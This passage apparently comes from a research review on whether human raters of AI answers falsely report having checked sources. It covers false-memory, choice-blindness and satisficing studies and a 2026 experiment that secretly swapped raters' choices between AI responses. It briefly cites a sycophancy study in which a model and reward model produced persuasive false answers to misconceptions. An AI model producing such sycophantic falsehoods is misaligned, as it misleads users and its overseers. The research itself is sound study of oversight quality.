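Most raters repeat the same few acts all day, so they may remember opening citations but not whether they opened a particular one. Psychologists study a similar problem in habitual prospective memory, which is memory for things one means to do regularly, such as taking medication. In *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging* (1998), Einstein and colleagues asked younger and older people to perform an action exactly once on each of 11 trials. People sometimes left it out and sometimes did it twice. Both errors were more common among older people and when people had to divide their attention.

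Someone who repeats the action has presumably forgotten doing it. An omission is harder to interpret, because the person may have forgotten the task or may have believed it was already done. Only the second possibility resembles confabulation. *Loads and loads and loads* summarises research by Marsh and colleagues that came closer to separating the two. Participants had to respond whenever certain targets appeared and press a different key if a target came up again, so their choice of key indicated whether they thought they had responded before. Older adults were more likely to forget that they had responded, while younger adults were more likely to claim falsely, during the task, that they had responded to an earlier target.

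A rater who has opened 39 citations has plenty of memories from which to construct a false memory of opening the fortieth. In most rating work, though, the subject changes from one item to the next, which should help the rater tell the memories apart. False memories are a greater risk when the items are alike, such as when someone judges forty answers to the same question.

Repeated checking also dulls the memory of each check. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy people repeatedly check a simulated gas stove. Their memory of the last check became less vivid and detailed, and they trusted it less, although it remained largely accurate. If a rater's real checks leave only dim memories, they are harder to distinguish from checks the rater only intended or assumed they had made. But people who distrust their memory should be more willing to say "I'm not sure", if the form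 lets them. The study is therefore good evidence that a rater's memory of real checks can become vague, but much weaker evidence that a rater will remember a check that never took place.

### Actions that people heard or said they had done

In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type on a computer after warning them not to touch the ALT key. The computer then appeared to crash, and the experimenter falsely accused the students of pressing the key. Bücken and colleagues report that 28% came to believe the accusation. They cite a figure of 63% from a later study by Nash and Wade, who showed people doctored video of themselves committing the supposed offence.

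People can press a wrong key without noticing, so the students had a reason to doubt themselves, but nobody opens and reads an article by accident. The accusation also came from the person in charge, right after an alarming event. Raters rarely face anything so forceful, though a supervisor who asks "You did check this one, didn't you?" also suggests an answer, one the rater would much prefer to be true.

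The experiment by Bücken and colleagues resembles the tick-box more closely. Thirty people watched an experimenter perform 24 simple actions, such as crossing her arms or nodding. They performed eight of these themselves, imagined performing another eight, and did nothing with the rest. Then they sorted cards for all the actions into three piles, and put 95% of the performed actions and 75% of the imagined ones in the right pile. Next, they had to make a convincing statement about each performed or imagined action ten times. Most of the statements were true, but they had to keep claiming to have performed one action that they had only imagined, and keep denying one that they had performed.

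When the participants sorted the cards again, 16 of the 30 moved the falsely claimed action from the "imagined" pile to the "performed" pile. All of this took place within about half an hour. No one moved the falsely denied action from "performed" to "imagined", though one person moved it to the "nothing" pile. The average number of imagined actions sorted correctly fell from 6.0 to about 5.4 out of eight. The re-sorting of the falsely claimed action accounts for nearly all of that fall, so the participants had not become confused in general.

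Because people knew they were saying something false, the result suggests that a rater who knowingly ticks "sources checked" without checking may later believe some of those ticks. However, the participants had also imagined the falsely claimed action and watched someone perform it, and either could have contributed to the result. Bücken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the claim from that of the imagining, because nobody made false claims about an action they hadn't imagined. Some people may also have sorted the card by what they had just been saying. Ticking a box also takes less thought than repeating a sentence ten times in a convincing voice, so it may affect memory less.

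### When confabulated checks should be common

Like these experiments, rating work involves a lot of repetition and a fair amount of suggestion, since guidelines, forms and AI-written answers all remind the rater of checking. But raters usually fill in the form within minutes of reading the answer, while most of the experiments tested people between a day and two weeks later. The incentives also differ, since Neszmélyi and Pfister offered a bonus for good performance, whereas a rater may have something to lose by admitting that they did not do a check.

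If the mechanisms carry over to raters, sincere false reports should follow a pattern. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on raters.

- They should be more common in end-of-shift declarations, audits and disputes than in forms that raters complete item by item.
- Raters who usually check and occasionally skip should make more of them than raters who hardly ever check. Someone who opens one link in fifty has few real memories to confuse with the missing one, and can't plausibly assume having opened it.
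- They should mostly concern quick, uniform checks such as clicking on a citation. Running code takes longer and leaves an output that the rater can remember or fail to remember.
- They should nearly always take the form "I looked and found nothing wrong". A check that exposes an error interrupts the routine, and a rater who invented one would have to invent the error too. Confabulated checks should therefore gather around approvals.
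- Distraction during the task should increase them, and careful reflection afterwards may not undo the damage. In their third experiment, Lange and colleagues asked people to consider the source of every pose they recalled. This brought errors down to about the level of guessing, but only for poses that people had watched without also having to remember a sequence of digits or taps.

Screening out people with suggestible memories probably wouldn't avoid the problem. In *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, Nichols and Loftus gave many people three standard tests, including one on imagination inflation. They found that people who developed false memories in one test were not especially likely to do so in another. Tests of raters' reports would have to vary the delay, the wording of the question and what the rater watched.

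False memory is the least convincing explanation when a rater reads one answer, opens no sources, and ticks "sources checked" a few seconds later, because the rater has had no time to forget and only one item to remember. The rater may have ticked the box from habit without considering whether it was true, but a deliberate shortcut or a loose reading of "checked" would explain the tick just as well.

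## Rival explanations: unreported awareness, knowing shortcuts and checks never promised

A rater can falsely tick "sources checked" without any failure of memory. The rater may notice that the tick is wrong and let it stand, or may have skipped the check on purpose to save time. Or nobody may have asked for a check, and the rater never meant to claim one. Sincere confabulation can account only for the false reports that these explanations don't cover.

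### People who notice and say nothing

Much of the case for sincere confabulation assumes that people who accepted and explained a swapped choice hadn't noticed the swap. Moore and Haggard questioned this assumption in *Commentary on ‘How Something Can Be Said About Telling More’* in 2006, a year after the first swap experiment appeared. They suggested that participants might suspect a problem but not want to tell the experimenter. Participants may also find it easier to invent a reason than to accept that their own choice went wrong, particularly when little depends on which face is prettier. Moore and Haggard proposed trying moral questions, which people care about more. The park survey described earlier did that, and most people still accepted at least one reversed answer. But they were explaining themselves to a researcher, so politeness remained a possible explanation.

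Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for covert detection, meaning that people notice a swap without saying so. They ran two experiments with 64 people in all. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. For 16 of the pairs, they then saw a single picture for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. Eight times, this was the picture they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. They then revealed the swaps and asked people to mark the ones they remembered on a sheet showing every pair.

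People objected at the time to 56.4% of the swaps. Including the ones they later marked on the sheet brings the total to 92.1%. They marked 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, but only about 3% of the pairs the computer had not swapped. The ten people who had never objected still marked, on average, nearly seven of their eight swaps.

The second experiment showed 23 people black-and-white faces, like those in the original studies. They objected to 59.8% of the swaps at the time, and their marks on the sheet raised the total to only 71.7%. This time they marked 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 9% of the untouched pairs.

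In both experiments, people's pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at the pictures they had chosen, whether or not they objected to the swap. From pupil size alone, the researchers could tell better than chance whether the computer had swapped a picture, but not whether the person had objected. People who didn't object therefore seem to have been about as surprised as those who did.

Participants gave mundane reasons for keeping quiet. Thirteen people in the first experiment who objected to some swaps explained why they let others pass. Eleven thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected a fault in the experiment (they could give more than one reason). Of the ten who never objected, nine took the swaps to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant who did not report the swaps reacted to the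 first two with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway.

These people gave fluent reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made, so such reasons, which had looked like a sign of false belief, can occur without it. Similarly, if the software ticks "sources checked" by default, a rater may see the tick, assume that this is how the form works, and submit a false report without believing it.

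It is much less clear how often silence hides awareness. Grassi and colleagues pool their experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report, but this average of 83% and 29% describes neither experiment. The colour photographs were easy to tell apart and remember, and the faces weren't. In the experiment with faces, people even forgot swaps that they had certainly noticed, since they marked only 53% of the ones they had objected to aloud. A rough correction is possible. Let n be the share of silent swaps that people noticed. Suppose they later marked these as often as the swaps they had objected to, and marked the remaining silent swaps as often as untouched pairs. Then

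share of silent swaps marked = n × (share of objected-to swaps marked) + (1 − n) × (share of untouched pairs marked)

For faces this is 0.29 = 0.53n + 0.09(1 − n), so people noticed a little under half of the swaps they let pass. For the photographs, where people marked 87% of the swaps they had objected to, the estimate is about 95%. Both figures are probably too low, because saying something aloud makes it easier to remember. Even so, they suggest that people missed many of the swapped faces and hardly any of the swapped photographs. Two AI answers to the same question may be as distinct as the photographs or as alike as the faces, so neither figure applies directly to raters.

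People also marked the sheet only after learning about the swaps, and hindsight can create memories of noticing. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports an experiment in which 23% of people said afterwards that they had noticed an altered answer, but 65% of those couldn't say which country it had been about. Grassi and colleagues have a good answer to this, because their participants had to pick out particular pairs, and 30 of the 41 in the first experiment mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them. Still, participants could have known by the end that the computer sometimes showed the wrong picture without having recognised each swap as it happened.

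The swaps that people neither objected to nor marked should be the best test of whether anyone missed a swap entirely. The first experiment had few of these, and the usable pupil recordings covered only 16, from 11 people, with no reliable widening. In the second experiment, pupils widened on these swaps too, which Grassi and colleagues take as further evidence of awareness. But a widened pupil shows only that something surprised the person, who may then have decided that they had misremembered and sincerely accepted the picture. Grassi and colleagues themselves think a convincing card trick can persuade people that the swapped choice was their own, and they consider this a reasonable response to strong evidence. A rater persuaded in the same way by a false record would still make a false report and believe it, which is all that confabulated verification requires.

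The choice-blindness researchers at Lund University do not seem to have replied to Grassi and colleagues in print, but they had already measured pupil size, with a different result. In an experiment described in Pärnamets (2015), *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, 76 people chose between faces on a screen and could press a button to say that they had preferred the other one. They did so on 59% of the swaps. Their pupils were wider and their responses faster on those swaps than on the ones they accepted. Pärnamets argues that these differences help to rule out the idea that people were just going along with the experimenter, presumably because someone who notices every swap should be equally surprised by all of them. According to Grassi and colleagues, a later version of the study also found some widening on unreported swaps, which the researchers attributed to mental effort.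 That version had no memory test, so people could have noticed some of the unreported swaps and missed others.

The gap between immediate and later reports varies from study to study, which also fits a mixture. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at once and between 55% and 58% afterwards. Younger children choosing between toys reported about half at once and hardly any more later. In the original experiment with faces, most swaps went unreported even in the later interviews. So some people who say nothing know about the swap and others don't, and the proportion depends on who they are and what they are looking at.

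*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) argues that silent awareness makes no difference to AI training, because a rater who notices a swap and doesn't object supplies the same label as one who never noticed. That is true of the label, but awareness matters a great deal for prevention, because a better form or a private question can get the truth only from raters who noticed the swap.

### Raters who skip checks on purpose

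Moore and Haggard also distinguish between knowing what one is doing and knowing why. They think people generally know what they are doing, and confabulate about the action itself only when the situation is unusually ambiguous or the brain is damaged. Even brain damage may leave this knowledge intact. They quote an interview with a patient who peeled and ate an apple he thought belonged to the examiner. The patient knew he was eating it, and his only explanation was that it was there. If raters also know what they are doing, someone who ticks "sources checked" seconds after reading an answer knows whether they opened the sources, and a false tick is usually a deliberate shortcut.

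Survey researchers call this way of saving effort satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less effort than the task asks for. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. To answer a question well, people have to understand it, search their memories, weigh what they find and fit the result to the options offered. Some do all of this half-heartedly, while others skip the searching and weighing and pick whatever looks reasonable. Krosnick expected satisficing to increase with the difficulty of the task and decrease with people's ability and motivation. If the same is true of rating work, raters would be most likely to skim and approve the answers that are hardest to check.

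Satisficing isn't lying. A rater who skims two answers and prefers A has made a poorly grounded judgment, but has misreported nothing. It becomes a lie when the rater adds "sources checked" while knowing that this is false, and whether that is worth doing depends on what the alternatives cost. A rater facing an unchecked citation can do one of three things:

- make the check, which costs w × t, where t is the time it takes and w is what the rater's time is worth;
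- claim the check without making it, which costs q × L on average, where q is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss;
- admit that they haven't checked, which costs d, such as the pay for a rejected item.

In an invented example, a check takes four minutes and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, so checking costs $1. Reviewers catch one in fifty false claims of having checked, and getting caught costs the rater $20 of future work, so a false claim costs 40 cents on average. Admitting to a skipped check costs 50 cents, so lying is the cheapest option. If reviewers caught one false claim in ten, lying would cost $2, but the rater still wouldn't check, because admitting to the skipped check would now be cheapest. Catching more false claims therefore makes reports more honest, but it only leads to more checking if the project also pays for the time checks take or makes admitting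 to a skipped check cost more than doing it. Many people dislike lying and will be honest even when it costs them a little, so the example shows a temptation to lie but doesn't predict what every rater will do.

The method of payment affects w × t directly. Someone paid by the hour keeps earning while searching a library catalogue for an article, but someone paid per item earns nothing extra for the search. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality interactions on Upwork, a freelancing platform where they could easily pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. But the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the total. When one type of model took longer to respond, these workers told the researchers, who raised the pay to make up for the lost time.

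Raters on that project also had little to gain from checking. Bai and colleagues judged the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They didn't select workers by the quality of their labels, so looking up a citation would have earned a worker no credit. When the researchers later compared some of the labels with their own judgments, they agreed with only about 63% of them. This doesn't show how many workers skipped checks, since people also disagree about which answer is more helpful. The project dates from 2022, and today's raters may work on quite different terms.

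Deliberate shortcuts and sincere confabulation should differ in which checks raters falsely report. Raters who skip checks to save time gain most by skipping slow ones, such as running code or reading a long source, and should skip more of them as a deadline approaches. False memories should mostly concern quick, repetitive checks. If raters often claim to have run code they never ran, false memory is an unlikely explanation.

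But a rater only has a reason to lie if someone expects the check. Many projects have expected very little.

### Projects that never asked for a check

Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They didn't expect much fact-checking, though, and they report that workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, which one click would have revealed. The workers may have satisficed, or they may have thought that judging honesty meant judging whether an answer seemed honest. Bai and colleagues don't report that any workers claimed to have clicked the links.

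Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, went further and told raters not to consult outside sources. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision. For each one, five raters compared an answer that corrected the misconception with one that argued for it persuasively, which gave 1,330 comparisons. To make the false answers as convincing as possible, the researchers had a model write 4,096 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best. Raters saw only the user's message and the two answers, and were asked which answer was better. The researchers wanted to know how well people can supervise AI on subjects in which they aren't experts.

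The raters tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When a rater preferred the false answer, the label was wrong and the rater hadn't checked the facts. But no rater had lied about checking or misremembered it, because the researchers had ruled it out. If someone later took these labels as evidence that the facts had been verified, the raters would not be responsible for that mistake.

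Most instructions are less explicit. Coyne points out that some requests to raters are so vague that they fit any of the roles designers might have in mind. "Which answer is better?" seems to be one of these, so a designer may treat a rater's mere preference as evidence about the facts. Written reasons can mislead in the same way. For example, a rater may write "sources checked" and mean only that the citations looked right.

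This explanation is strongest for general preference labels and vague words such as "accurate", and weakest for tick-boxes that name a particular act. If the question is "Did you open every cited source?", loose wording can't explain a "yes" from a rater who opened none.

### Judgments that raters make up on the spot

Some ratings may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often give answers that reflect no opinion they held before someone asked. They start from survey research of the 1960s, when Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions months apart and got answers that were close to random on some issues. People give such answers, which researchers call non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people weigh real considerations but form the judgment on the spot from whatever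 comes to mind, so they may choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of 10% mortality.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to an AI were. The researchers paired very similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is higher than the overall 20%, presumably because the raters who contributed most of the pairs were more consistent.

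In 44 of the PRISM cases, a rater gave clearly different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases by what seemed to have gone wrong. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classed 14 (32%) as judgments made on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four looked like task errors. In one, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, probably because they hadn't read it carefully the first time. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

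The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The sorting also depended heavily on content. When an answer gave people no plausible basis for a preference, the researchers counted an inconsistent score as a non-attitude, so they would probably have counted a careless error in rating a greeting as one too.

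In the PluriHarms data, people sometimes scored a request's harm very differently when it was reworded. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a rewording of it. However, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons, and three pairs are limited evidence for a general claim.

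The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters make harmful requests look more acceptable than they are. Part of this could come from the scale, however, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if they paid no more attention. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

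Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether the raters were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and subject of the item. This is a fair answer to the idea that a few careless people caused the whole problem, but it doesn't rule out satisficing, because someone can pass an occasional attention check and still skim most items. Ghafouri and colleagues do expect people to have real and stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and they think many of the comparisons used in RLHF are like this.

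Whether the article about medieval bakers exists and whether the rater opened it are matters of fact, but the rater may have no settled belief about having opened it, much as people have no settled opinion on some political questions. Suppose the rater ticks "sources checked" to finish the form, without considering whether it is true. When a supervisor asks a week later, the rater puts together an answer from what they usually do and how the question was phrased. The rater would then be confabulating in the interview, even though the tick was neither a lie nor a sincere mistake. If this is right, interviewers who look for confabulated checks will produce some of them. The two datasets can't test this extension of the argument, because they contain opinions and no records of what raters did.

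### How to tell the explanations apart

One project could contain all of these cases, and one rater could fit several of them in a single week. The important question is how common each one is. Paying raters for honest reports, questioning them later, and showing them logs of what they did should help to separate the cases.

A bonus for honesty has to reward reports that match the log, including an accurate "not checked". A bonus for reporting checks would pay people to lie. The cash incentive that Grassi and colleagues offered doesn't show what an honesty bonus would do, because it didn't reward people for reporting a swap. The researchers told about half the people in their first experiment that picking the higher-rated photograph would improve their chances in a prize draw, and this made no clear difference to how many swaps people reported.

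Later questions should carry no penalty, or raters who took shortcuts will keep claiming they checked. They should also come soon, since the experiment with repeated false statements described earlier suggests that people can come to believe a claim they knew was false when they made it. Raters' reactions to the logs are the hardest evidence to interpret, because a rater who lied has good reason to act surprised. It would help to offer the bonus first and show the logs afterwards. A rater who loses money by turning down an easy chance to say "not checked", and is then surprised by the log, is much more likely to have been sincere.

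The predictions below follow from the explanations, and nobody appears to have tested them together on raters.

| Explanation of the false report | If honest reports earn a bonus | If someone asks later, without blame | If raters see their own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater noticed it was false and said nothing | False reports fall, because speaking up now pays | Many say they had doubts, and can often name the items | Little surprise; some say they blamed the software or a wrong click |
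| The rater skipped the check on purpose | False reports fall sharply and "not checked" becomes common | Many admit it if they trust the promise of no penalty | No real surprise, though some may feign it or dispute the log |
| The rater never meant to report a check | Little change until the form says what "checked" means, then a sharp fall | They explain that the sources looked right, and say the same whenever anyone asks | They accept the log and dispute what "checked" meant |
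| The rater had no belief about it until someone asked | More answers of "not sure", if the form allows them | Answers change with the wording of the question and from one occasion to the next | They accept the log readily, with mild surprise at most |
| The rater sincerely believes the check took place | Little change, apart from some gain from thinking harder | They stand by the report, and such claims grow more common with delay | Real surprise; some suspect that the log is incomplete |

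## The choice-blindness experiment on raters of AI text

Nobody appears to have tried those tests on raters, but a researcher has tried the original choice-swapping trick on them. In an experiment published in March 2026, 50 people compared AI-written responses online, and the software secretly swapped some of their choices before asking them to explain. This task is closer to rating work than judging faces or stockings is. The raters let 91% of the swaps pass without objecting, but their written reasons suggest that they had lost track of their choice in far fewer cases.

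### What the raters did

The participants came from Prolific, the site that Neszmélyi and Pfister also used. They had to be fluent in English, use a desktop computer and have an approval rate of at least 95% on the site. The researcher presented the task as an evaluation of AI responses and gave each person 20 pairs, drawn at random from a pool of 300. The pool came from the public dataset of Bai and colleagues, so raters had already compared these responses for Anthropic. Each response was 50 to 500 characters long. The researcher left out pairs with nearly identical wording, but some remaining pairs may still have been quite similar.

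For each pair, the participant read the preceding conversation, saw the two responses side by side and picked the better one. After ten of the 20 choices, there was a 0.8-second pause, then a new page with a prompt to explain the choice in writing. The page showed one response under the line "You selected this response as the better one." This was true on six of the pages, but the other four showed the response the participant had just rejected. The response had no A or B label, so participants could check it only against their memory.

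The form rejected reasons that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, and participants could not paste text into it. The researcher looked for objections in these reasons, so anyone who wanted to object had to do so in the box meant for explaining the choice. But participants had several chances to notice the swaps, because four of their ten explanations concerned one. Grassi and colleagues found that people became more likely to object as the swaps went on.

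Two AI systems then read every reason separately and decided whether the participant had reported the swap. They counted only an explicit statement that the response on the page was not the one the participant had selected. Someone who only criticized the displayed response would still be recorded as having missed the swap, even though it would be odd to criticize one's own choice. The scoring scheme labelled every reason without an explicit report of the swap "confabulated".

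By this rule, participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Eleven of the 50 participants made all 18 reports. The reporting rate is close to the 13% in the original experiment with faces.

### What they wrote about the swapped responses

The more informative step came next. Another set of AI systems compared each reason with both responses and judged which one it described.

| What the written reason fits | Swaps | Share of the 182 unreported swaps | Example |
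|---|---|---|---|
| The participant says the response is the wrong one | 18 | – | "I believe you might have the responses mixed up" |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 | 38% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The response that replaced it | 42 | 23% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 39% | "Good response. I like it" |

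The participant who praised the list of steps was looking at a response that contained one, but had picked a response that didn't, so the list can't have been the reason for the choice. This is the same kind of invented reason as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde.

The remark about Columbus, by contrast, matched the response the participant had chosen, not the one on the page. The participant had read both responses moments earlier and may have written from memory, hardly looking at the page, or may have seen that the page was wrong and defended their real choice anyway. Neither case would count as confabulation, because the remark may well have been the real reason for the choice.

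Only 42 of the 182 unreported swaps, or 23%, clearly show raters basing their reasons on a response they had rejected. In the 69 cases like the Columbus one, raters seem to have remembered what they had chosen well enough to describe it. Reasons such as "Good response. I like it" would fit almost any response, so a reviewer couldn't tell from them whether the rater still knew which response they had picked.

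### Why the raters may not have objected

Someone who takes choice blindness at face value would point out that participants had made each choice only moments before, yet a false line on a web page led them to accept, or at least not dispute, 182 responses they had rejected. On this view, many of the 71 vague reasons belong with the 42 invented ones, since people who don't notice a swap won't always mention anything specific. Excluding the 69 reasons that fit the original choice leaves 113 of the 200 swaps (56.5%) in which people may have sincerely taken the wrong response for their own.

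Grassi and colleagues would score the same reasons differently, because in their own experiments they counted a clear and explicit reference to the original choice as a report of the swap, even if the person did not complain. If all 69 reasons met that standard, reported swaps would rise from 18 to 87, or 43.5%. This is a maximum, since some of the 69 may be too loosely worded to qualify, but it is not far below the 56% and 60% that they found with photographs and faces. Much of the apparent gap between the studies could therefore come from scoring.

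The 42 invented reasons may not be sincere either. Like the people who never objected in the photograph experiment, online raters may knowingly go along with the page, since they have to give a reason and the line above the response shows what they supposedly chose. Some participants in the 2026 experiment did describe the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

Satisficing would explain the vague reasons most simply. A participant who skimmed both responses would remember little about either and have little basis for objecting to the wrong one. "Gives sufficient information required", another of the vague reasons, takes almost no thought to write and satisfies the form. If these participants were satisficing, they should be just as vague about responses they did choose, which can be checked using the six unswapped explanations from each participant.

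Some participants may also have had no real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue is true of many ratings. Such choices can be unstable even without a trick. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had originally found one response only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29, not much more than the half expected by chance.

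Three days is much longer than the few moments between choice and explanation in the swap experiment, so this doesn't show that people forget their choices at once. It suggests that many choices between AI responses are weak, and people seem less likely to object when a weak choice is swapped. In the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on a nine-point scale raised the odds of an objection by 48% for photographs and 73% for faces. When two faces were similarly attractive, the odds were less than a third of those for dissimilar faces. A rater who thinks two responses are about equally good may be shown the one they didn't choose, decide it is good enough, and give an honest reason for liking it. That rater has changed their mind and need not have a false belief about the original choice.

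The written reasons aren't enough to determine how common each of these cases was. The 69 reasons that fit the original choice are strong evidence against treating 91% as the rate of confabulation. The rate of sincere confabulation could be lower than 23%, because some of the 42 people may have noticed the swap when they gave their explanations, or higher, because some of the 71 vague reasons may have come from people who were sincerely mistaken.

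### How precise the 91% is

The researcher gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%. A standard formula produces this interval for 200 independent trials, but these trials came from 50 people, with four swaps each. Someone who objects to one swap is probably more likely to object to the next, whether because they read carefully, don't mind complaining or have become suspicious. Four swaps from one person therefore provide less information than one swap from each of four people.

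A rough correction reduces the number of trials accordingly:

effective number of swaps = 200 / (1 + 3ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's four outcomes are. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 200 swaps count as independent observations. If each person either objects every time or never does, ρ is 1 and there are only 50.

The results show some clustering. If every swap had the same independent 9% chance of being reported, about 34 people would have reported none, but 39 did. The other 11 made 18 reports between them, and every possible way of dividing those reports gives a ρ between about 0.2 and 0.45. At those values, the experiment is about as precise as one with 85 to 125 independent swaps, and the interval widens to somewhere between 85–95% and 83–95%. Marchant and colleagues and Grassi and colleagues both handled this problem in their experiments with a statistical model that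 gave each participant their own tendency to object.

The correction is modest, and the scoring rule matters far more. Counting references to the original choice as reports would lower the share of unreported swaps from 91% to as little as 56.5%, well outside any of these intervals. The researcher also reports a large effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.96. That is the value you get by comparing 91% with 50%, but there is no particular reason to expect people to miss half of the swaps.

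### AI systems as judges of the reasons

The two AI systems that looked for explicit objections agreed on every reason. This is plausible because a sentence like "This is not the answer I selected" is hard to misread. It is harder to tell which of two responses a reason describes, especially when both cover the same subject.

Four AI systems first classified the reasons, without knowing which swaps participants had reported. A manual check of all the classifications changed three borderline cases. Three more AI systems then reviewed the reasons that seemed to describe the swapped response and reclassified 13 by majority vote. That left 42 reasons in the category, down from 55 if all 13 were moved out of it. Because the review covered only this category, it could remove reasons that didn't belong there but couldn't add any that had been wrongly placed elsewhere, so 42 may be somewhat too low.

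Agreement among AI systems also doesn't rule out a mistake that they all share. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI system can stand in for human annotators, which requires people to annotate a modest sample of the same material. The researcher behind the swap experiment acknowledges that human validation of a sample would strengthen the results. There are only 200 short reasons, so people could code all of them. Two members of Grassi's team did this with their participants' spoken explanations, and they agreed on 97% of those for photographs and 91% of those for faces.

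### How production rating differs

Professional rating platforms often keep both responses on the screen. A rater who doubts that they chose the response shown can then reread the other one instead of relying on memory, and would probably catch more swaps. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading as they compared responses and found that they do reread the text. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but repeatedly switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

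Many projects also don't ask raters for a written reason. The researcher points out that writing one may make people think harder about the response and notice that it is the wrong one, or they may produce an explanation just because they were asked for it. The wording of the form matters too. For example, NVIDIA's set opening phrase would make raters restate their choice before explaining it.

Marchant and colleagues let participants object to a swap by pressing a button saying "I chose the other card", which appeared alongside the reasons they could select. Participants still reported only about one swap in five in the first laboratory experiment and 14% in the second. A third experiment, with 442 people from Prolific, changed only the welcome message. People were slightly more likely to report the first swap when the message presented the research team as inexperienced than when it presented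 the team as competent, but the difference had disappeared by the second swap.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a vague sense that something is wrong, and that they speak up only if this feeling is strong enough. The threshold depends on how likely they think an error is and on the possible downside of mentioning it. In the online experiment, people who had read the message about an inexperienced team also disputed more unswapped choices (3.9% against 2.4%), which fits this account. Professional raters could differ from Prolific participants in either direction, so the 91% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for any commercial project. Someone who has worked with faulty software for months may readily blame the platform, while someone who worries about rejected work may prefer not to complain.

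As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with human raters. The same paper tests AI judges, and *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests whether language models detect tampering with their own output, but neither test shows what people would do.

### Memory for a choice and memory for a check

The experiment tested whether raters remember which response they chose. It did not test their memory of checking a response. The false line on the page misstated only which response the participant had picked, so participants who accepted it were wrong about a choice they had made, whereas a confabulated check never took place. Even if all 182 unreported swaps had been sincere mistakes, they would not count toward the rate of confabulated verification, because none of them involved a false report of a check.

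The reasons that matched the original choice are some evidence that raters remember what they have just read and done. A related experiment with experts provides more. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

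Afterwards, the experts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they had to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those arguments may have persuaded them, so their reasons weren't necessarily false, but they often left out where the reasons had come from. Like the students in the detergent study, they were more aware of what they had done than of what had influenced them.

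If raters are similar, their reports of having opened a source should be more reliable than their explanations of why they approved an answer. However, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked about a few substantial decisions in a single analysis, which are much easier to remember than one citation among forty. They also didn't give anyone a false record of their decisions, so their results don't show how accurately experts would remember their decisions after seeing one.

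## Reported checks compared with recorded checks

The most direct way to find false verification reports would be to ask raters what they checked on each item and compare their answers with a process trace, which is a record of what they did, such as the pages they opened, the text they read and the time they spent. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for raters or for ordinary users of AI answers, though separate studies have logged what people do or asked them about it. Hospital researchers have come closer by comparing ticked checklists with videos of the same operations.

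### How much of the answers raters read

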